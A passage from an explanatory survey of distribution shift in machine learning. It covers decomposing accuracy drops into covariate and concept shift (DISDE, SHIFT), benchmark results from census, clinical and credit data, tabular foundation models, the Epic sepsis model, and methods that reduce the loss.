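3. Give each source case the weight π / ((1 − α)π + α(1 − π)), where α is the target's share of the pool. Give each target case the weight (1 − π) / ((1 − α)π + α(1 − π)).
4. Take the weighted average of the source losses and the weighted average of the target losses. These estimate the two means over shared inputs.
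5. Subtract neighbouring averages to get the three terms.

With equal samples, a perfect classifier in the bank example gives salaried applicants a 25% probability of coming from the target and self-employed ones 50%. The weights on source cases are in the ratio 1 to 2, so the weighted source error is

(0.75 × 1 × 10% + 0.25 × 2 × 20%) / (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2) = 14%

If the pool held nine source cases for every target case, the classifier's probabilities would drop to 3.6% and 10%. The formula in step 3 corrects for this and restores the ratio of 1 to 2.

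The domain classifier must score cases that it was not trained on, so Cai and colleagues split the data into parts and score each part with a classifier fitted to the others. They also recommend checks from causal inference. For example, the average of π should be close to α, and about 30% of the cases with π near 30% should come from the target. If a classifier separates the populations almost perfectly, they probably share few inputs, and the estimates will be very noisy because they rest on a handful of heavily weighted cases.

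Confidence intervals must account for errors in the classifier as well as sampling noise in the losses. Cai and colleagues prove that the estimated terms are approximately normal in large samples, even if the classifier's error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. The proof assumes that π stays away from 0 and 1 and that the classifier smooths the data slightly less than would be best for prediction. They estimate standard errors by resampling the data many times, refitting the classifier and recalculating the terms each time. Their theory covers samples of half the data, drawn without replacement. The ordinary bootstrap, which draws full-sized samples with replacement, gave similar results, and they recommend it for routine use.

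### Three case studies

The table gives the terms for the case studies in percentage points of accuracy lost. The last column is the bootstrap standard error of the relation term.

| Case | Harder familiar inputs | Changed relation | Unfamiliar inputs | Total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 | 8.42 | 0.97 |
| Employment, trained only on ages up to 25 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 | 17.43 | 0.43 |
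| Employment, ages up to 25 over-represented | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 | 7.45 | 0.97 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 | 7.40 | 0.40 |
| Satellite images, aligned features | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 | 7.03 | 0.40 |

The first row is the earlier employment model, which lacked education as an input. The decomposition correctly identifies the changed relation as the main cause of the drop, attributing three quarters of it to that change (95% interval about 4.4 to 8.2 points). Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland by 9 points, more than the whole relation term, probably because education also helps to predict employment within each state.

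In the two age cases, the relation between inputs and employment was the same by construction, and age was among the inputs. The estimated relation terms are within one standard error of zero, as expected. The model trained only on people up to 25 lost accuracy on people unlike any in its training data. Age was the domain classifier's most important input, and a model trained on more people of all ages reached 73% accuracy on the general population, up from 66%.

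When young people were only over-represented, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, with no new labels for training. Cai and colleagues connect this to the larger term for harder familiar inputs. But the term for unfamiliar inputs was still more than twice that size, and a developer who took it literally would have collected more data. "Unfamiliar" includes inputs that are merely less common in the source, so reweighting is worth trying whenever the source contains some cases of every kind.

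The satellite case tests for the failure of aligned representations described in the previous section. The task is to classify land use, with images from before 2013 as the source and images from 2016 on as the target. Cai and colleagues compared ordinary training with DANN, the alignment method from that section. They used each network's last hidden layer in place of the raw pixels, so the relation term compares images with similar hidden values.

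As intended, DANN cut the two feature terms from 7.4 points to 1.7. But the relation term rose from zero to 5.3, and DANN was no more accurate on the target than ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues' one-dimensional example predicts this pattern. The evidence comes from one trained DANN network, so the standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

### The split depends on the recorded variables

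DISDE divides the loss according to the variables the analyst gives the domain classifier, which need not be the model's inputs. Consider the earlier example of an unrecorded variable U, with the two populations swapped. At some input x, U is yes for 60% of source cases and 20% of target cases. The output is yes for 90% of cases with U = yes and 50% of cases with U = no. The frozen model predicts yes for every case at x, so its error rate there rises from 26% in the source to 42% in the target.

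| Variables used for the split | Harder familiar inputs | Changed relation | Unfamiliar inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x alone | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| x and U | 9.6 | 0 | 6.4 | 16 |

Both rows are correct for the same model, because recording U turns the concept shift into a covariate shift, as shown earlier. An analyst who suspects that a particular variable is missing can therefore add it to the split, without retraining the model, and see whether the relation term shrinks.

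However, adding every available variable would be a mistake, because each one leaves the populations with fewer inputs in common. In the extreme case, if a column records which dataset each case came from, the populations share no inputs and the sum is undefined. Chen and Xia's paired concept shift would still have a value, but as shown earlier, it can be large even when the relation has not changed.

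### The choice of shared distribution and loss

The formula for the shared distribution is a convention too. Cai and colleagues also consider the smaller of p and q, and the sum p + q restricted to inputs where the smaller of the two is at least some fraction of the larger. In the bank example these give:

| Shared distribution | Harder familiar inputs | Changed relation | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
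| pq/(p + q) | 1.5 | 12 | 9 |
| Smaller of p and q | 2.5 | 15 | 5 |
| p + q, fraction at least 0.1 | 0.8 | 10 | 11.7 |
| p + q, fraction at least 0.5 | 7.5 | 30 | −15 |

The last row differs so much because the stricter threshold excludes salaried applicants, which leaves only the self-employed. When Cai and colleagues reran the census cases with these alternatives, the conclusions changed little, except that the results of the threshold version depended on where they set the threshold. They advise against that version. A relation term of 12 is therefore the average rise over a particular mix of applicants, and an analyst who reports it should describe that mix.

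The relation term also measures a change in loss, not in excess risk, so it can be negative even when the model's excess risk has risen. Cai and colleagues offer a variant that instead splits the regret, which is the model's loss minus the loss of a model trained on the population in question.

One test of this variant used an employment model trained on all ages, with people up to 25 as one population and people 18 and over as the other. The shared inputs are roughly ages 18 to 25, where employment is hardest to predict, so moving from the shared ages to all adults raised the model's accuracy. The regret also rose, because a model trained on adults gained more accuracy over the same step. The variant needs enough target labels to train a good target model.

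DISDE compares only two populations at a time, and the loss must be an average over cases. It doesn't apply to the F1 score, for instance, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model flags.

### Which subgroups lose accuracy

In the bank example, the relation term of 12 points averages a rise of 30 points for the self-employed and none for salaried applicants. Several methods give more detail than this average. *Why Did the Model Fail?* treats the possible causes of a performance change as players in a cooperative game and divides the change among them, which requires a known causal graph of the variables. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) dropped that requirement in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*. They score each variable by how much of the variation in performance changes it explains.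 They also point out that economists have split income gaps between groups in a similar way since 1973, using the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a framework that replaces the scores with hypothesis tests, which need less data. The user chooses the smallest subgroup size that matters and the largest acceptable rise in loss. One test checks whether concept shift has raised any such subgroup's loss by more than that limit, and another checks the same for covariate shift. To test for concept shift, the method uses part of the data to predict the loss at each input in both populations and marks the inputs where the predicted rise exceeds the limit. It then tests the marked group on the rest of the data, so that a group picked out by chance does not count as a finding. Subgroups must reach the minimum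 size in both populations, so the bank's students would never be tested.

If a test finds a subgroup, SHIFT looks for the variables responsible. For concept shift, it constructs a hypothetical target relation in which the probability of a yes depends only on what that probability was in the source and on a few chosen variables. If this relation reproduces the rise in loss in every subgroup, within the limit, the method flags those variables. It therefore flags variables when the test fails to reject the hypothetical relation, which is the reverse of the usual practice. In a small sample the test rarely rejects, so the method may flag variables unrelated to the shift. Singh and colleagues leave an expert to decide which flagged variables are real causes.

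Singh and colleagues tried SHIFT on a network trained to predict public health insurance coverage in Nebraska and then used in Louisiana, where its accuracy was 13.7 points lower. With the concept shift test, they found a subgroup, about half of the Louisiana sample, in which accuracy fell by 19.4 points. Of five groups of variables, the demographic ones could explain the loss. They then compared repairs by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random covered person above a random uncovered one. The original model scored 69.2% in Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone on all variables gave 73.0%, and updating it only for the affected subgroup and the demographic variables gave 74.8%.

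Full retraining also hurt performance on one subgroup, where the AUC was 41.8%, compared with 66.4% after the targeted update. The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, so the advantage of the targeted update is plausible but not established.

The second case is a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 points when it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency department visits for both kinds of shift. The two hospitals extracted that number from their records differently, and after the researchers corrected the difference, the covariate shift test no longer found a harmed subgroup.

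A negative SHIFT result is weaker evidence than a positive one. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each population and a concept shift confined to one subgroup, SHIFT detected the shift in 56% of draws, compared with 26% and 6% for two standard kernel tests.

*Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) looks for subgroups in which two populations differ. In synthetic data, it recovered the true subgroup with high precision when the effect was strong. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) attributes changes in a model's average prediction to changes in subgroup sizes. It needs no labels, so it cannot detect a pure concept shift.

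In credit scoring, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) first checks whether a changed mix of borrowers or a covariate shift explains a drop in performance, then attributes any remaining drop to model decay. This remainder is less informative than DISDE's relation term because it also includes any error from the earlier steps.

### Recording faults and missing labels

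As in the readmission case, a fault in the data can look like a changed relation. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a music streaming service whose model predicts which users will cancel. If a failed database join recorded zero activity for half of the users, their true activity and risk of cancelling would not change, but a recorded zero would now often belong to an active user. The relation between recorded activity and cancelling would have changed, and DISDE would classify this as a concept shift. Retraining would make the model rely less on the activity data, but the better remedy is to repair the join.

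Leest and colleagues consider the harder case where target labels have not arrived yet, so DISDE cannot run. Without them, two common methods estimate performance from labelled source data. Reweighting assumes that only the mix of users changed, while optimal transport, as used here, assumes that only the recorded values changed and that each user's outcome stayed the same. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, next to the error from assuming that the score had not changed.

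| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works when its assumption holds, but when both changes happen together, both methods do worse than assuming no change. Leest and colleagues use monitoring of the data pipeline to find out which recording faults occurred, reproduce those faults in the labelled source data, and adjust for the change in users. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, handling the two changes separately generally improved the estimates. Without target labels, the approach still cannot detect a real change in how likely equally active users are to cancel.

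## How large is the loss in real data?

Frozen models can lose more than 20 percentage points of accuracy when applied in another state or city. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured such losses with WhyShift, a collection of tests built from census and traffic records. They trained 22 learning methods, with 200 settings each, always on labelled source cases. They used DISDE, the method of Cai and colleagues from the previous section, to split the best XGBoost model's accuracy drop into parts.

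The table lists eight of their transfers. The last column shows how well a model's source accuracy predicts its target accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Outcome predicted | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from changed relation | R² of source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $50,000 or more | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Income of $50,000 or more | California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
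| Change of address within a year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income of $50,000 or more | Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

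The relation changed most between places. This change accounts for about 9 of the 10.3 points in the move from California to Puerto Rico. It accounts for less than one point in the only comparison of two years, but one state and one task are too few to conclude that time mainly changes the inputs. Liu and colleagues created the shift in the last row by sampling Californians according to age, so the relation should be the same in both groups, and DISDE correctly attributes none of the loss to a change in it.

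Across all tests, 169 source–target pairs had a drop of more than 8 points. The changed relation caused over half of the drop in 87% of these pairs, and over 60% of it in 70%. (The paper's introduction and the published version both put the share of pairs where the changed relation was the main cause at 80%.) In about one pair in six, the changed relation caused between 50% and 60% of the drop, so a different choice of shared distribution could bring its share below half. These figures cover only large drops, so they don't show how often the relation changes when a model is moved to a new setting.

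Liu and colleagues suspect that the main cause is missing variables, such as local economic conditions that a census form does not record. They also checked five popular tests in which a model is trained on the largest demographic group in a dataset and predicts for the smallest. These models did nearly as well on the smallest group as the best models trained on that group. The tests therefore contain little concept shift, and a method that does well on them may not be robust to it.

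*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to every ordered pair among 51 US regions, for three census tasks (income, change of address and public insurance). This gives 2,550 pairs per task and 7,650 in total, each with 20,000 training cases and 20,000 test cases. DISDE again attributed most of the drops to changed relations. However, the 7,650 results are not independent, because each region's data appear in 100 pairs per task, so a single state with unusual insurance rules can produce dozens of large drops.

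### Drops that nobody has split

Most studies report only the drop in accuracy. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, collected 15 yes/no tasks in which the source and target data differ in one respect, such as region, school or type of insurance. They tuned boosted tree models on each task's source data and scored them on its target data.

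| Outcome predicted | What separates source from target | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| Repayment of a home equity loan | Outside estimate of credit risk | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 |
| Hospital readmission within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 |
| High level of lead in a child's blood | Household poverty | 5.1 |
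| Voting in a presidential election | Region | 2.6 |
| Income of $56,000 or more | Region | 1.3 |

The median drop over all 15 tasks was 5.1 points. This figure probably overstates the typical loss, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a statistically significant drop.

The reported drops are not divided between changed relations and changed inputs. In an exploratory analysis, tasks with a larger change in the share of yes answers had larger drops (a correlation of about 0.7), while the measured size of the concept shift had no clear link to the drop. This is only weak evidence that concept shift matters little, because either covariate shift or concept shift could produce the first correlation by changing the share of yes answers.

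The measure of concept shift is also poor. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes calculating it by training a network on the source data, feeding it source inputs and then target inputs, and comparing the distributions of its hidden values. This calculation uses no target labels. A pure concept shift doesn't change the distribution of the inputs or of the hidden values, so the measure is zero however wrong the predictions have become.

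Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024), in *TabReD*, cite Wild-Time, a set of five datasets (mostly not tables) on which performance fell by 20% on average over time. That figure combines every kind of shift. They also examined 100 datasets commonly used to compare models for tables. Of the ones without other defects, 53 may have drifted while they were being collected, but only 15 of those record the dates needed to test for it. Their own eight datasets, from tasks such as predicting loan default and delivery times, all have dates. When they trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones, the methods ranked differently than on a random split, and XGBoost's lead shrank.

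### Does source accuracy predict target accuracy?

Gardner and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on the original data predicts its accuracy on shifted data, with a correlation of 0.81 across 15 tasks and 19 kinds of model. Liu and colleagues found that it often doesn't, with R² as low as 0.04 for the accident data. The two results are compatible because the studies addressed different questions.

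The 0.81 figure pools all the tasks. Some tasks are easier than others, and an easy task is usually easy in both populations. This alone produces a high correlation, even if the models within each task are ranked in a random order. Liu and colleagues instead calculated R² separately for each source–target pair, which is the relevant comparison for someone choosing between models for a particular use.

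Within a pair, the prediction was best where the inputs caused the drop (R² of 0.75 and 0.84) and worse where the changed relation did. The pattern is loose, though. The changed relation caused the entire drop in the taxi data, where R² was 0.51, but only 60% of the drop in the accident data, where there was almost no correlation. R² also depends on which models the analyst includes, and adding some very bad ones that fail on both populations would raise it.

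The loose link between source and target accuracy fits the earlier calculation, in which a shrunken and an inflated model had the same source risk but their target risks differed by 1.6. A developer can use source accuracy to discard poor models, but after a strong concept shift it is little help in choosing among the good ones.

### Pretrained models for tables

Tabular foundation models are networks pretrained on a very large number of tables. Like the in-context models discussed at the start, they infer the input-output relation from labelled rows in their input, so they count as frozen when those rows come from the source.

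Cheng and colleagues tested TabPFN v2, a model of this kind, on nine shifted datasets from WhyShift and TableShift, reduced to at most 50,000 cases each. They ranked seven models by accuracy and three other measures. CatBoost and XGBoost, which both use decision trees, had average ranks of 2.0 and 2.25, while TabPFN v2 had 4.25. TabPFN v2 trailed XGBoost by a wider margin on the datasets with concept shift than on those with covariate shift. This suggests that pretraining gives no special protection against a changed relation, but the comparison covers only nine datasets, and the two groups contain different tasks.

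Newer models lose performance too. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them, including TabPFN v3 and Google's TabFM, on three TableShift tasks. They supplied source rows as examples, with no fine-tuning. AUC was lower on target cases than on source cases by 0.003 to 0.060, with the largest drops for lead in children's blood and the smallest for voting. TabFM and another large model, LimiX, needed too much computation to run on the voting task.

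On the home loan task, boosted trees lost 22.6 points of accuracy in one study, while the foundation models in the other lost at most 0.06 of AUC. AUC depends only on how a model ranks the cases, so it stays the same if every predicted probability is too high by the same amount. Accuracy can fall sharply in that situation, because many cases end up on the wrong side of the cut-off. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different models, but it fits a frozen model that still ranks borrowers fairly well while its predicted probabilities are too high or too low overall. That error is much easier to repair than a wrong ranking.

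Loza and colleagues conclude that better source performance is still associated with better target performance. The pattern is less clear in their home loan results. Source AUCs were all between 0.70 and 0.74, target AUCs varied more, and two models with middling source scores, TabICL and TabICLv2, did best on the target.

*Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 datasets. Some use random splits, and others test on later periods or on groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Tabular foundation models were clearly best on half of the datasets, and at least one equalled the best conventional model on another fifth. After adjusting for other properties of the data, only having more than 100,000 training rows and testing on unseen groups were significantly linked to poor results for these models. Testing on later periods had no significant effect of its own, since many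 of those datasets were also large. The study ranks models and does not measure how much accuracy each one loses, so a top-ranked model could still lose a lot.

Its data preparation may also have put TabPFN-2.6 at a disadvantage. For datasets with groups, it altered or removed the column that identifies the group, and the model improved substantially without that step.

### A sepsis model in hospitals

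Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records for many US hospitals, supplies a model that estimates each inpatient's risk of sepsis. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version was a regression with static coefficients, so hospitals used it as a frozen model.

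In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on their own hospital's records. The test covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives an AUC of 63%, compared with the 76–83% that Epic had reported and the 50% expected from guessing. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis during their stay.

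The difference of 13 to 20 points does not measure how much the relation changed between hospitals, because the tests differed in at least two ways. Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which includes cases that clinicians miss. Redefining the output changes the relation, as in the earlier example of suspicious payments, but it would do so even for identical patients in the same hospital.

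The researchers also removed scores from patients whose alert came after a clinician had already intervened. These alerts can count as correct predictions in a test, but they are useless in practice. Removing them changes which cases the test includes.

Later research found that Epic's sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Covariate shift, concept shift or both could explain this. Separating them would require scoring patients from Epic's training hospitals and from Michigan with the same definition of sepsis and the same rule about late alerts, then applying a method such as DISDE.

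Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUCs for the first version range from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. According to TechTarget, Northwell Health researchers reviewed 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools at 34 sites and found a mean AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model.

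Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. Hospitals train it on their own data, and it uses a newer definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 in a study of 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. Performance still varied a lot between institutions, and the model produced many false alarms. Local training probably explains part of the improvement, but the second version also replaced the regression with boosted decision trees and changed the outcome it predicts, so we can't tell from these figures how much local labels helped.

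A model can also transfer well to another health system. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, developed at Duke Health, on 205,005 emergency department visits at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960.

### Photographs and questions about facts

Concept shift is less common in image tasks. People usually label an image by looking at it, so the pixels contain nearly everything that determines the label. A photograph of a dog is labelled "dog" in any country. Liu and colleagues expect a strong concept shift only if the labelling is very noisy. Consistent with this, the changed relation caused almost none of the drop for the satellite images in the previous section under ordinary training. By contrast, the census records used in the income and insurance tasks omit much of what determines a person's income or coverage.

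When language models answer questions about current facts, the correct answer can change while the question stays the same. For example, "Who is the prime minister?" may have a different answer after an election. Because the input has not changed, more text from before the election cannot help.

Suppose a model would answer 90% of a test's questions correctly if nothing had changed, but the answers to 10% of the questions have changed since training. If it gives the old answers to those, its accuracy is 81%, a loss of 9 points. A search tool that adds a current document to the prompt works like recording a missing variable, because it gives the model an input that the answer depends on. If the tool finds the right document for 80% of the changed questions, and the model uses it correctly in 90% of those cases, accuracy rises by 7.2 points.

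Search can also make answers worse. If misleading documents spoil 5% of the correct answers to the unchanged questions, this removes about 4 points, leaving a net gain of only about 3. The benefit of supplying current text therefore depends on both how many answers have changed and how good the search is.

### What reduced the loss

A model trained on 20,000 Californians did badly in Puerto Rico, and adding one variable recovered most of the loss. To find out why the model did badly, Liu and colleagues trained a separate model on labelled cases from each place, weighting both samples towards the inputs the two places share. They then fitted a small decision tree to find where the two models disagreed most, which was among college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

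These jobs depend on communication, and people in Puerto Rico mostly speak Spanish, so the researchers guessed that English proficiency was the missing variable. The Census Bureau had recorded it, but the dataset did not include it. When they added it and retrained the model on Californian data, accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.4% to 79.7%, while accuracy in California stayed at about 82%. The gap between the two shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

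The same variable made no significant difference in South Dakota. A new input helps only if its distribution or effect differs in the target. Finding such an input took labelled target cases, knowledge of the place, and some luck that the census had asked about it.

Liu and colleagues also improved accuracy by adding 250 labelled cases from Puerto Rico to the training data of five kinds of model. Cases from the group that the decision tree had identified raised accuracy more than randomly chosen cases did.

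Zeng and colleagues used even fewer labels. They turned each census record into sentences such as "The age is 40" and used a language model to convert the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. They then trained a small network on the embeddings, because the language model's general knowledge might make up for some missing variables. On the 500 pairs with the largest concept shift in each task, embeddings raised the F1 score by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 for change of address, compared with the same kind of network trained on the ordinary inputs, but lowered it for public insurance.

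Fine-tuning the small network on 32 labelled target cases then raised its insurance score by 5.4 points on the 500 worst pairs, to 2.2 points above XGBoost. The average gain over all 2,550 insurance pairs was only 1.2 points. Labels therefore helped most where the relation had changed most, as the theory predicts.

The method uses 32 labels for fine-tuning and another 32 for choosing the settings. To check whether this was the best use of the labels, Zeng and colleagues also tried using all 64 to choose settings. Splitting them was clearly better for change of address and insurance, but only marginally better for income. Adding Wikipedia's description of each state's economy raised the fine-tuned insurance score by another 1.4 points on average but lowered the score for change of address.

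As few as 32 cases can improve a network with thousands of inputs, possibly because much of the error is simple, such as a wrong overall level or cut-off, and a few small steps from the source weights can correct it. A user with only 32 labels cannot easily confirm the gain, because at an accuracy of 75% the standard error from 32 cases is 7.7 points, which is larger than the gain. Zeng and colleagues could detect it because they averaged over hundreds of pairs and scored each one on 20,000 cases.

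Robust training, which uses no target labels, helped little. One such method, distributionally robust optimization (DRO), minimises the loss on the worst population within some distance of the source. In tests by Liu and colleagues, DRO was competitive in three of seven settings and fell behind in the others. Methods that rebalance groups or classes, or that enforce fairness between groups, did about as well as the plain XGBoost model they were built on.

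Gardner and colleagues found that many robust methods, including invariant risk minimization, shrank the gap between source and target accuracy by being less accurate on the source, with no gain on the target. A smaller gap is therefore a misleading measure of success, and users should compare target accuracy instead.

DRO improved markedly when Liu and colleagues chose its settings by accuracy on labelled target cases instead of source cases. The same change also improved the tree models, so at least part of the gain came from using the target labels.
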